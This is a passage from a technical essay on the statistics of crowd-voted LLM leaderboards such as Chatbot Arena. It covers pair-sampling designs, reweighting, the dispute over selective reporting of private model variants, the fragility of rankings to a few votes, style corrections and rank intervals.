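The left-hand side multiplies the information in one more vote on the pair by the current variance of the pair's estimated gap. If this product exceeds the limit for some pair, moving votes to that pair would improve the design. When all models are equally good, each vote carries ¼ unit of information, and dividing the votes evenly among the pairs gives every gap a variance of $4(M-1)/N$. The product then equals the limit for every pair, so an even division is the best design.

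As the scores move apart, the best design stops using some pairs. Suppose the gap between models A and B equals the gap between B and C. An inequality that Kahle and colleagues derived implies that the best design never compares A with C once each model beats the next 74% of the time, a gap of 184 points. In their example with four models, the design omits the first pair when the scores span about 300 points. By 630 points, only the three pairs of neighbouring models remain, each with a third of the votes.

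If the scores in that example are even further apart, dividing votes evenly takes up to twice as many votes as the chain, because half of them go to pairs whose winner is almost certain. By the same reasoning, the factor for $M$ models can approach $M/2$. Scores at the top of Arena's board are much too close together for this extreme to apply.

The best design depends on the scores, which the experiment is meant to find out. Kahle and colleagues suggest running a small screening experiment to get rough scores, then choosing a design that suits those scores. An adaptive method repeats these two steps throughout the experiment.

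A chain also has a serious weakness, because its votes can't be used to check the product rule. They give one win rate for each gap, so the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly whatever the votes are. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) represents a pair without votes as a missing line in a graph of the models. For each such pair, the design relies on the formula instead of on voters.

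The best way to choose pairs depends on the purpose. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs of answers for people to label so that a model trained on those labels performs as well as possible. They value precise estimates of the preferences only as far as those estimates improve the trained model.

### Dueling bandits

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and the player must choose which machine to try next. In the dueling version, each trial reveals only which of two options won. Researchers who studied dueling bandits mostly wanted to find the single best option. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to finding a top group, such as the top ten, or the whole order.

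They rank each model by its average win probability against the others, which requires no Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\tau_i=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}.$$

To find the top ten, their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Every model that does not yet have a place meets a randomly chosen opponent.
2. The algorithm updates each of these models' share of wins.
3. A model enters the top ten once its share exceeds that of the eleventh model by a safe margin, and drops out once it falls below the tenth by the same margin.

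After $t$ rounds the margin is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(125M\ln(1.12\,t)/\delta\big)}{t}},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of a mistake that the user will accept. With 427 models and a 5% chance of a mistake, a model that is 10 percentage points clear of the border needs about 26,000 battles. One that is a single point clear needs about 2.65 million. These numbers are so large because the guarantee covers all the models at once and every round. The ratio between them shows where adaptive sampling saves votes. A site that gave every model the same number of battles would have to give all of them 2.65 million.

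Heckel and colleagues also proved that assuming the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no win probability is close to 0 or 1. This is consistent with the large benefit of pooling votes in a Bradley–Terry fit, because an average win probability also pools all of a model's battles. If $N$ votes are spread evenly over $M$ equally good models, a score gap calculated from average win rates has a variance of about $4M/N$, almost the same as the Bradley–Terry fit's $4(M-1)/N$. Most of the benefit therefore comes from estimating one number per model instead of one per pair.

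The drawback is that a model's average depends on which other models are included. If a developer entered ten versions of a model that A beats easily, A's average would rise without any change in A.

### Ranking by sorting

Computer scientists have also treated ranking as a sorting problem. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, trace this work to Jamieson and Nowak, who in 2011 assumed that the items are points in a space with few dimensions. If a judge prefers whichever item is closer to an ideal point, a few answers are enough to roughly locate that point, and many other comparisons become unnecessary. This assumption fits one person with consistent preferences better than it fits a crowd.

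In 2017 Maystre and Grossglauser analysed quicksort under the Bradley–Terry model. Quicksort picks one item, compares all the others with it, splits them into winners and losers, and repeats this within each group. For 427 models it needs about 4,000 comparisons on average, out of 90,951 possible pairs. With one vote per comparison the order will contain mistakes, but under Bradley–Terry these mostly involve models of similar strength, because a much weaker model rarely beats a stronger one. To be confident of each comparison, a site would have to collect many votes on it and decide when to stop.

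### Arena's rule

The 2024 Chatbot Arena paper by Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS aimed at every pair's win probability. Its rule draws each pair $a$ with a chance proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval:

$$P(a)\ \propto\ \frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{n_a}}-\frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{n_a+1}}\ \approx\ \frac{\sigma_a}{2\,n_a^{3/2}}.$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of votes the pair already has, and $\sigma_a$ measures how much the votes vary. In the simplest reading, $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of a single vote, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

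Suppose two pairs have the same $\sigma_a$, but one has 100 votes and the other 1,000. The next vote would reduce the first pair's standard error by 0.000496 $\sigma_a$ and the second's by 0.0000158 $\sigma_a$, so the first pair is about 31 times as likely to be chosen. How closely matched the models are matters much less. If one model wins 90% of the time, $\sigma_a$ is 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the pair gets 0.6 times the weight of an evenly matched pair with the same number of votes.

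Even that difference largely corrects itself, because a pair that falls behind in votes gains weight. In the long run, a pair's vote count is proportional to $\sigma_a^{0.4}$, so the rule mainly evens out the counts. A 90–10 pair ends up with 82% as many votes as a 50–50 pair, and a 99–1 pair with about half as many.

A pair with no votes has an infinite weight, so each pair needs a first vote before the formula can apply. The rule also keeps some randomness. The correction for unequal sampling described below needs each pair's chance of being drawn to be strictly between 0 and 1, and always showing the pair whose interval would shrink most would make every chance either 0 or 1.

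### The test of the rule

LMSYS tested the rule by simulation. It fitted Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 real votes, treated those scores as true and generated new votes from them. It then compared the confidence intervals under adaptive and random sampling.

| Target | Random sampling | Adaptive sampling | Extra votes for random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win probabilities to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 votes | 4,400 votes | about 54% |
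| Scores to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 votes | 16,400 votes | 5% |

The gain for win probabilities probably comes early in data collection. If the simulation included all 50 or so models then on the site, 4,400 votes come to fewer than four per pair, and random sampling spreads so few votes very unevenly. With an average of five votes per pair, about 12% of pairs have two votes or fewer, and their intervals are very wide. With an average of 500, nearly all pairs are within 10% of the average, which leaves little for adaptive sampling to even out. However, adaptive sampling still did better than random sampling at every sample size tested.

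Choosing which models to pair could improve scores less than win rates, because every score draws on votes from many pairs. Suppose 50 equally good models have ten votes on every pair, except that A and B have never been compared. A table of win rates would have no entry for A against B. But both have been compared with the other 48 models, so the standard error of their score gap is only 2% larger than it would be with ten direct votes.

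The precision of a model's score depends mostly on its total number of battles, and random sampling already keeps these totals nearly equal. With an average of ten votes per pair, the count for one pair typically varies by about 32%, but a model's total over its 49 opponents, about 490, varies by only 4%. Optimal design theory also leaves little room for improvement, since dividing the votes evenly is best when models are equally good and nearly best when they are close.

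A rule designed to estimate scores would use the quantity in the D-optimality test, which is the information in a vote multiplied by the uncertainty of the fitted gap between the two models' scores. It would give a new model many battles, because all of its gaps are uncertain, and match it with opponents of similar strength. LMSYS's rule instead treats each pair separately.

A precision of 0.3 on the scores equals 52 Elo points, more than the 34 points between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. The simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the test did not count mistakes in the ranking. The test therefore does not show how much adaptive sampling would help readers tell the leading models apart.

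### When the choice of pairs changes the ranking

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, any set of pairs that connects all the models eventually leads to the same scores. But if preferences form a cycle, the choice of pairs can decide which model ranks first.

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. A site that collects votes only on A–B and B–C rates A about 70 points above B and B about 70 points above C, so A comes first and C last. A site that collects votes only on B–C and C–A puts B first and A last. Both sites could collect millions of votes from the same crowd and report tiny confidence intervals, but neither could detect the cycle because each lacks votes on the third pair.

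Smaller differences in sampling have smaller effects, but they can favor different models as the ranking changes. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and a site doubles the chance of every pair that includes the current leader. While A leads, its wins over B and its losses to C both count double. An ordinary fit to those votes puts C 17 points above A, and A 17 points above B. Once C leads, the extra battles help B, and once B leads, they help A.

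### Inverse-probability weighting

To avoid this, a site can correct for unequal sampling by giving each vote a weight of 1 divided by the probability that its pair was chosen. The scores then describe the population that LMSYS chose, in which every pair is equally common.

Let $\ell_a(\xi)$ be the average log-likelihood of a vote on pair $a$, given scores $\xi$. If the site draws pair $a$ with chance $P(a)$, the average over all votes is $\sum_a P(a)\,\ell_a(\xi)$, so frequent pairs dominate the fit. With the weights it becomes

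$$\sum_a P(a)\cdot\frac{1}{P(a)}\,\ell_a(\xi)=\sum_a\ell_a(\xi),$$

which treats all pairs alike. For example, suppose a site collects 400 votes on the 60% cycle and draws A–B half the time and each of the other pairs a quarter of the time. It gets 200 votes on A–B with a weight of 2 each, and 100 on each of the others with a weight of 4 each. Every pair then has a total weight of 400, and the three models tie, as they would under even sampling. Without weights, A would be 28 points above B.

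Under adaptive sampling, each pair's chance of being drawn can change after every vote. The weights still work if the site records the chance that applied when it drew each pair. That chance depends only on earlier votes, so each weighted vote is still correct on average.

Weighting adds noise because a few votes get large weights. Suppose three equally good models receive 1,000 votes, 90% of them on A–B and 5% on each of the other pairs. A weighted fit would estimate the three gaps with the same average variance as 219 evenly spread votes, and an unweighted fit would match 277 evenly spread votes. Most of the loss comes from the uneven sampling, and the weights add to it. But with the same split of votes and the 60% cycle, the unweighted fit would put A about 65 points above B, and more votes would not remove that error.

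LMSYS also used weights to estimate each pair's win probability. Its formula divides a model's wins by the pair's expected number of battles instead of the actual number. Suppose a pair was expected to have 100 battles but by chance had 110, and each model won 55. The formula gives each model 55%, while the ordinary win share is 50%.

In LMSYS's sampling rule, $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of these weighted votes, and it is larger for rarely drawn pairs. The published rule therefore pushes the counts closer to equal than the simple calculation suggests. $\sigma_a$ also depends on which model's wins the formula counts. For a 90–10 pair, it is about three times as large when the formula counts the favourite's wins as when it counts the underdog's, although the votes carry the same information either way.

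### A minimum chance for every pair

Weighting cannot correct for a pair that is never chosen, because there are no votes to weight. A pair with a tiny chance of being chosen is almost as bad, since a single vote on it could outweigh thousands of others. LMSYS's confidence intervals therefore require every pair's chance of being chosen to stay above some fixed positive number.

One way to guarantee this is to mix adaptive sampling with even sampling. If a site draws every fifth battle evenly from all pairs and uses an adaptive rule for the rest, each pair keeps at least a fifth of the chance it would have under even sampling, so no vote gets more than five times its weight under even sampling. The drawback is that the adaptive rule chooses only four-fifths of the battles.

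### What Arena does in practice

Arena's descriptions of its sampling differ from the published rule. Elsewhere in the 2024 paper, LMSYS wrote that the site had been concentrating votes on models with similar performance. This is closer to the best design for widely spread scores than to a rule that evens out vote counts.

The policy that LMArena published in May 2025 gave each model a sampling weight. A new model had a weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes, and 1 after that. The ten highest-scoring models had a weight of 3, which LMArena justified as better for visitors, who prefer good answers. In its *two year celebration*, LMArena also said that it aimed to serve the best models and to settle the scores of new ones quickly.

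These weights depend on a model's age and rank, while the published rule uses the number of votes on each pair, so the two can favor different pairs. Suppose two top-ten models have 1,000 votes against each other and two ordinary models have 100. If all four models are closely matched, the published rule makes the ordinary pair about 31 times as likely to be chosen as the top pair. If the site draws pairs in proportion to the product of the two models' weights, the May 2025 policy makes the top pair nine times as likely to be chosen as the ordinary pair.

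The policy makes estimates more precise for top models and less precise for ordinary ones. Suppose 50 equally good models are in rotation: three new ones, ten in the top group and 37 others. The top ten would fill 36% of the places in battles, instead of 20% under even sampling. In a weighted fit, 100 votes would measure the gap between two top models as precisely as about 138 evenly spread votes, but the gap between two ordinary models only as precisely as about 46. For the average gap, the equivalent would be about 56. That may be a sensible trade-off, since most readers look at the top of the list.

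It also means some developers' models get more battles than others, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized as unfair. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it favours the best models "regardless of provider".

The 3,000-vote threshold gives a new model a 95% interval of about plus or minus 12 points. LMArena could stop earlier if the interval was narrow enough to separate the model from its neighbours. By April 2026, the minimum for listing a model was 1,000 votes, which gives an interval of about plus or minus 21 points, though Arena said it typically collects more votes.

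Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, no longer included numerical sampling weights. Arena described each public model's chance of being sampled as "typically uniform", with adjustments such as more battles for new or leading models. An undated and apparently later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the adjustments but leaves out the examples. Outsiders can still estimate the chances from the battles that Arena releases, but they can't calculate them from the policy.

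Arena corrects for unequal sampling when it fits the scores. The weights LMArena announced in July 2025 use how often each pair actually appeared instead of its recorded probability of being chosen, so a pair that happens to appear more often than expected does not gain influence. LMArena listed reweighting among the upgrades of the preceding months when it announced Arena-Rank, so the leaderboard may have run for more than a year without the weights in the 2024 paper.

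Arena states in both versions of its 2026 policy that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set", which is too strong because some pairs have no chance of meeting. A model that left the site in 2023 cannot face one that arrived in 2026. Arena also requires at least one public model in every battle, so two unreleased models never meet while both are in testing. For models that have never met, the scores depend entirely on the Bradley–Terry formula, and no weighting can correct them if the formula is wrong.

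## 2025: errors the intervals leave out

The confidence interval beside an Arena score shows how far the score might move if a new random sample of visitors voted on the same models. It does not include the error that arises when a developer looks at several scores and publishes the best one, or when a model changes during voting.

In April 2025, researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities analysed data on 2 million battles and 243 models. They concluded in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favoured a few large developers. Cohere enters its own models on Arena, and the study began after Cohere noticed that one of them was getting few battles. Arena responded to each charge.

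### The best of many variants

A developer who tests several variants in private can release only the one that voters liked best. To find out how common this was, the Cohere team used a script to collect 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The answers pointed to 64 unreleased models from ten developers. Meta had 27 on the text leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10.

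Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants and each receives about 4,800 votes, which gives a standard error of 5 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of the ten will by chance be on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 7.7 points, above the true value. Its 95% interval has the usual width but is centred on the inflated score, so it contains the true one only 78% of the time.

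| Equally good variants | Average excess in the best score | How often its 95% interval contains the true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 points | 95% |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 93% |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 78% |
| 27 | 10.0 points | 50% |
| 50 | 11.2 points | 28% |

Arena put the gain at about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for the same case, but its formula, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for $N$ variants with standard error $\sigma$, is accurate only for very large $N$. For identical variants, the exact calculation gives 14.3 points, or about 12 if a quarter of the votes are ties, which is close to Arena's figure.

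### Luck and real differences

The larger numbers in the dispute come from variants that really differ in strength. The Cohere team simulated a family of models with an average score of 1,200 and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average. A summary box in the paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants, the figure that Arena attacked. Arena fairly objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, since the result depends almost entirely on it. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and nobody outside the large developers knows how much their variants differ.

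The paper also calls the whole gain a bias, although most of it would be real. In one of its examples, the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The best observed score is then about 47 points above the average. About 43 of those points reflect how much more Arena's voters like the chosen variant, and about 4 are luck. Arena is therefore right that a large gain has to come from a model its voters like better.

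A real gain can still be unfair. In another simulation, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several variants. Arena replied that every developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The Cohere team found no private models from academic labs, which suggests that those labs did not use private testing but doesn't show that they were refused it.

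The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. Arena pointed to rules it published on 1 March 2024, in which LMSYS (2024) promised to list only publicly released models. In April 2024, the programmer Willison (2024) quoted an LMSYS statement that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, so the practice was public. But in its reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules left this unclear.

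Cohere tried the method itself by entering the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, and the gap is only 1.1 standard errors. That does not refute the charge, because the experiment was about luck. A developer who publishes the higher score gains several places without improving the model. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of 2.2 standard errors. This makes a spread of tens of points between variants plausible, though one pair is very little evidence.

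The model that Arena's voters judge may also differ from the one the public gets. In April 2025 the leaderboard included Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a version customized "to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that people could download. Even if the votes for the experimental model were sincere, they were poor evidence about the downloadable one.

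### How fast the excess fades

Arena's main defence is that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" as fresh votes arrive. Luck in the old votes does not carry over to the new ones. If a variant had $n_0$ votes when it was chosen and then receives $n_1$ more, the average excess shrinks to a fraction $n_0/(n_0+n_1)$ of its original size. In the example with ten variants, 4,800 new votes cut it from 7.7 points to 3.8. Getting it below one point takes about 32,000 new votes in total, more than either of the top two models had in mid-November 2026. The excess therefore fades slowly if the old votes stay in the fit. Leaving them out would remove it at once but widen the interval.

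Until the dispute, Arena listed a privately tested model after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A model's first public score could therefore rest on the same votes that had decided which variant to release. Arena promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* contains this rule. If 27 equally good variants have 2,000 votes each, the highest-scoring one will score about 15.5 points too high at release and, if Arena keeps the old votes, still 7.8 points too high when the label is removed. The remaining error is slightly larger than the 7-point lead at the top of the board in November 2026.

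In September 2025, LMArena introduced a "preliminary" tag for every model tested anonymously before its release, however many variants the developer had tried. Arena (2026) kept the tag in its April policy, which requires "enough fresh votes" instead of a fixed number.

The Cohere team wanted Arena to go further by limiting variants to, for example, three at a time and permanently publishing every variant's score. The best score would still be partly luck, but readers who knew the number of variants could correct for it. Arena has not gone that far. LMArena said it published only the scores of released models because people can use those models and verify the results. Under the current policy, Arena shares the scores of unreleased models privately, and a developer may withdraw a model during testing. Many scores stay hidden. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, LMArena counted more than 300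 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models.

### Unequal shares of battles

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports large differences in how often models appeared. An unreleased Google model took part in 52 of 152 battles, or 34%, on its busiest day in the sample. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also reached 34%, one day after the date in its model name. The highest daily share for any model from Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%.

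These figures are maxima, so selection inflates them, as it inflates the score of the best of many variants. A developer with many models has more chances of getting a high figure by luck. With about 150 battles a day, a model with an 8% chance of appearing in each one could easily reach 14% on the best of 100 days. Luck cannot explain 34%, however. Arena's explanation was its policy of showing the best models more often.

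The published intervals already reflect the number of battles, but extra battles also give the developer more data, which is a more serious concern. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt the model receives, and many prompts recur. Cohere received 7.3% of its December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January 2025.

To measure how much such data helps, the team trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with an AI judge. Without Arena data, the model beat Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time. When Arena data made up 70% of the training examples, it won 49.9% of the time, a relative improvement of 112%, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. Arena objected that the ArenaHard test involved no human votes. The experiment shows that training on Arena's prompts can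 help on similar prompts, but it doesn't measure how many points a developer would gain on the leaderboard.

Another disagreement was mostly about definitions. Arena rejected a figure of 8.8% for the share of open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose weights are public under more restrictive licences. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

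### Retired models

The Cohere team counted 205 public models, out of 243, that had almost stopped appearing in battles by April 2025, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included about 88% of the open models and 80% of the proprietary ones.

A retired model keeps its old votes, which come from the voters and prompts of its time, and its confidence interval doesn't account for later changes in either. The share of prompts in languages other than English, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Suppose an old model and a current one are evenly matched in English, but the old one wins 70% of battles in Russian. They would get equal scores if they met only when all the prompts were in English, but once half the prompts were in Russian, the old model would win 60% of battles and should lead by 70 points.

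The team simulated the problem with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on one task and in 20% on the other, and the mix of tasks changed halfway through. Removing D at that point changed the final order of the models. A reversal this large is extreme, so the simulation shows that the error can happen, but not how large it is on Arena.

Another simulation, with seven models, compared only certain pairs and got four of the ranks wrong. This criticism is weaker because Arena's real network of comparisons was dense. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and did not dispute the argument about changing prompts.

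### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can also depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, rankings, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Testing every possible set is out of the question, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs alone. The researchers used a first-order approximation instead. They treated each vote's weight as a dial and calculated how fast the gap between two models changes as the dial starts to turn down from 1. They then assumed that the gap keeps changing at that rate all the way to 0. For models A and B, removing vote $n$ changes the gap by about

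$$-(e_A-e_B)^{\top}H^{-1}x_n\,(y_n-\hat p_n),$$

in the notation of the sandwich variance. The last factor is the surprise in the vote, and the rest measures how much a vote on that pair affects the gap between A and B. Upsets that involve A or B therefore have the most influence.

The procedure sorts the votes by this number, drops the most influential ones and fits the Bradley–Terry model again without them. Every change of leader it reports is certain, because the refit shows it directly. But the procedure can miss other changes, because several votes may have a large effect together even when each has little effect alone.

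Removing two votes from a set of Chatbot Arena votes changed the top-ranked model. In both, the January 2024 preview of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, once on a request for help with a Python package and once on a request for C++ project ideas. Without those losses, it moved from second place to first, ahead of the November 2023 preview. The researchers used GPT-5.1 as a judge, and it predicted that most users would have preferred GPT-4's answer both times.

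The last column of the table gives the number of removed votes that changed which models share first place when ranks are based on intervals. Under that rule, a model shares first place unless another model's interval lies entirely above its own.

| Data | Votes | Removed to change the top model | Removed to change the group in first place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
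| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

### A near-tie by another name

The two-vote result mostly reflects a tie between the two GPT-4 previews, which the confidence intervals would already have shown. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. Removing 1% at random typically shifts a gap by a tenth of its standard error. For the leader to change that often, the lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors, or less than one Elo point.

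Erasing a lead by removing a small percentage of votes can also sound more alarming than it is. Suppose A beats B in 5,100 of 10,000 battles, a lead of two standard errors. Removing 200 of A's wins, 2% of the votes, ties them. With a million votes, a lead of two standard errors is 501,000 wins to 499,000, and removing 0.2% of the votes erases it. In general, erasing a lead of $z$ standard errors in $n$ direct battles takes removing about $z\sqrt n$ votes, so for equally strong evidence, the percentage falls as the number of votes grows.

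When the researchers took the second-placed model out of the Arena data, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. The average model had about 1,800 battles, and the square root of that is about 42, so by a rough version of the same rule, the leader was still only about one standard error ahead of its next rival.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because experts judged carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which leaves larger gaps between scores. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

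The results for interval-based ranks only partly answer the objection. Changing the group in first place took 29 votes instead of 2, so using intervals made the top group much less fragile. But any rule with a cut-off has borderline cases. If only a small gap separates two intervals, a few votes can close it and let another model into the group, which is a much smaller change than reversing two models with clearly separate intervals.

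The method is more useful as an audit. It lists the most influential votes without assuming, as the usual intervals do, that votes are independent and come from one population. An analyst can read the conversations behind those votes and check whether the lead depends on a few odd ones. However, upsets on the list are not necessarily mistakes, and deleting only one model's losses would bias its score upwards.

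### Adding and reversing votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) applied the same approximation to votes that someone adds or reverses. On the Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine changed the leader. Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so it should have about twice the effect of removing one. On MT-bench, 46 reversals had the same effect as 92 removals.

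Their counts are upper limits, because a search guided by approximations may miss the smallest set. Huang and colleagues had changed the leader of Chatbot Arena with two removals instead of five, and the leader of WebDev Arena with 18 instead of 179.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a stricter test, which required the lower of two neighbouring models to move above the other with no overlap between their intervals. This took 13 times as many changed votes on average as a simple swap did. Between places 22 and 23 in the Chatbot Arena ranking, the number of removals rose from 2 to 19. These are still tiny shares of the data, but someone has to pick the votes for their effect. Changing the same number of votes at random hardly affected the ranking. People could also try to shift a ranking by voting dishonestly, and an ordinary confidence interval does not measure that error either.

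The framework also shows how leaving out a model can affect the rankings. When the researchers deleted the most influential model in the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places. Some movement is normal when votes are removed and many scores are close together. Arena's practice is also milder, because it stops showing retired models but keeps their votes.

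### Correcting for style

If voters respond to something that an analyst can record, the analyst can add a term for it to the Bradley–Terry fit. In August 2024 LMSYS began to do this for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text, under the name style control. With one feature, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}=\xi_A-\xi_B+\beta z,$$

where $z$ is the difference between the two answers, for example in length, and $\beta$ is the effect of that difference on the log-odds. The fit estimates $\beta$ from all the battles together with the scores. The scores then describe what would happen if both answers had the same length.

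Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are usually longer. If the fit attributes 0.2 units of log-odds to the extra length, about 35 points of the lead disappear. A would then win 55% of battles between equally long answers.

Correcting for length removes a bias if people mistake length for quality. But if A's answers are longer because they cover something that B's leave out, the correction unfairly lowers A's score. The votes alone aren't enough to tell which is the case, so the corrected and uncorrected scores measure different things.

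Using a single $\beta$ also assumes that style matters equally everywhere. In August 2025, LMArena noticed that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and it switched its search leaderboard back to the plain Bradley–Terry model while it studied the difference.

### Position and earlier conversation

Arena used the same technique for the battles that interrupt an ordinary chat, which it had been trying out in 10% of chats since March 2026. Before it began to count these votes in May, it found two biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the organization whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each:

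$$\ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}=\xi_A-\xi_B+\alpha d+\gamma s.$$

Here A is the model on the left, and $d$ is 1 if the battle interrupts a chat and 0 otherwise. One natural coding sets $s$ to 1 if only A comes from the same organization as the earlier answers, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise.

If models are placed on the left or right at random, position bias helps each model about equally often and hardly changes the ranking. The advantage from the earlier conversation does not even out. Suppose it is worth 0.2 units of log-odds, and 30% of the interrupted chats began with a Google model. In these battles, Google's models would gain about 10 points on average against other developers' models, while a small company's rarely chosen models would gain almost nothing. The effect on the leaderboard would be smaller because most votes come from ordinary battles, but without a correction it would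 still favor popular developers.

The added terms remove only the average effect of each bias. If voters favour the answer on the left more strongly when answers are long, a single coefficient cannot capture that difference. The terms also cover only biases that somebody has noticed. The confidence intervals from the corrected fit include the uncertainty about the size of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, but not the possibility that the fit needs another term.

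### Models that change under one name

A score also loses its meaning if the model behind a name changes. Suppose a model collects 2,000 votes, then improves by 40 points and collects 2,000 more. A fit to all 4,000 votes puts its score about 20 points above the old version's and 20 below the new one's. The 95% interval is about plus or minus 11 points, so it contains neither version's true score. More votes on the new version would slowly raise the score and narrow the interval, but the score would still match neither version.

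When Arena knows that a model has changed, it can list the versions separately. In March 2026, it added a date to the name of an older version of xAI's image model so that the plain name would refer to the latest one. The company hosting a model can also matter, so in September 2025 Arena listed the image model Seedream 4 separately for different hosts.

On 12 July 2026, Arena restricted the scores of claude-fable-5 on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards. The model had joined those leaderboards in mid-June, so this discarded its first weeks of votes. The notice gave no reason and did not mention the text leaderboard. A cut-off like this is the right remedy if the model or the way it ran changed around that date. In the example above, using only the newer votes would widen the interval from 11 points to about 15, but would centre it on the score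 of the version people can now use.

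## November 2025 onward: from uncertain scores to uncertain ranks

A model can drop in rank while its score stays the same. In mid-November 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder was third on the text leaderboard with 1,511 points. By 18 November, Arena had added Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 1,518 points, and Muse Wonder was fourth, its score unchanged.

A model's rank depends on every model's score, so errors in other models' scores affect it too. In mid-November, fifteen models had scores between 1,480 and 1,489, and an error of ten points could move one of them past all the others. If two models are exactly equally good, more votes make their scores more precise, but which one ranks ahead remains a matter of chance.

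A rank interval is the range of ranks a model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. LMArena began publishing these intervals in November 2025 and calls them rank spreads.

### The optimistic rank

Until then, LMArena had shown only the best rank a model could have. If $L_j$ and $U_j$ are the lower and upper ends of model $j$'s confidence interval, that rank is

$$\text{best}_i=1+\#\{j:\ L_j>U_i\},$$

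where # means "the number of". Only models whose whole interval lies above model $i$'s interval count against it. The formula appears in the 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, where LMSYS used it to guarantee that no model's rank understated its performance. It offered no protection against ranks that were too good.

LMArena acknowledged that the old rule favoured models with wide intervals, such as new ones with few votes. The board of mid-November 2026 shows the effect the rule would have had. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 1,487 points, plus or minus 4, from 41,402 votes. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,485, plus or minus 10, from 3,995 votes. K3's best possible rank was 11 and K3.1 Pro's was 9, so the old rule would have put K3.1 Pro two places above a model with a higher score and ten times as many votes. If K3.1 Pro had kept its score while further votes cut its margin to 4 points, its rank would have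 dropped to about 13. The effect was larger for a model from the research institute Ai2 with only 819 votes. Its score put it in 265th place, but its best possible rank was 225.

### The rank spread

The rank spread adds the worst rank a model could have:

$$\text{worst}_i=1+\#\{j\neq i:\ U_j>L_i\}.$$

A model's best rank is the one it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every rival's were at the bottom. Its worst rank is the one it would have in the opposite case. LMArena now sorts the models by score alone and shows the range from best to worst beside each rank. In the example from its announcement of the change, four models could have been first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best guess for first place.

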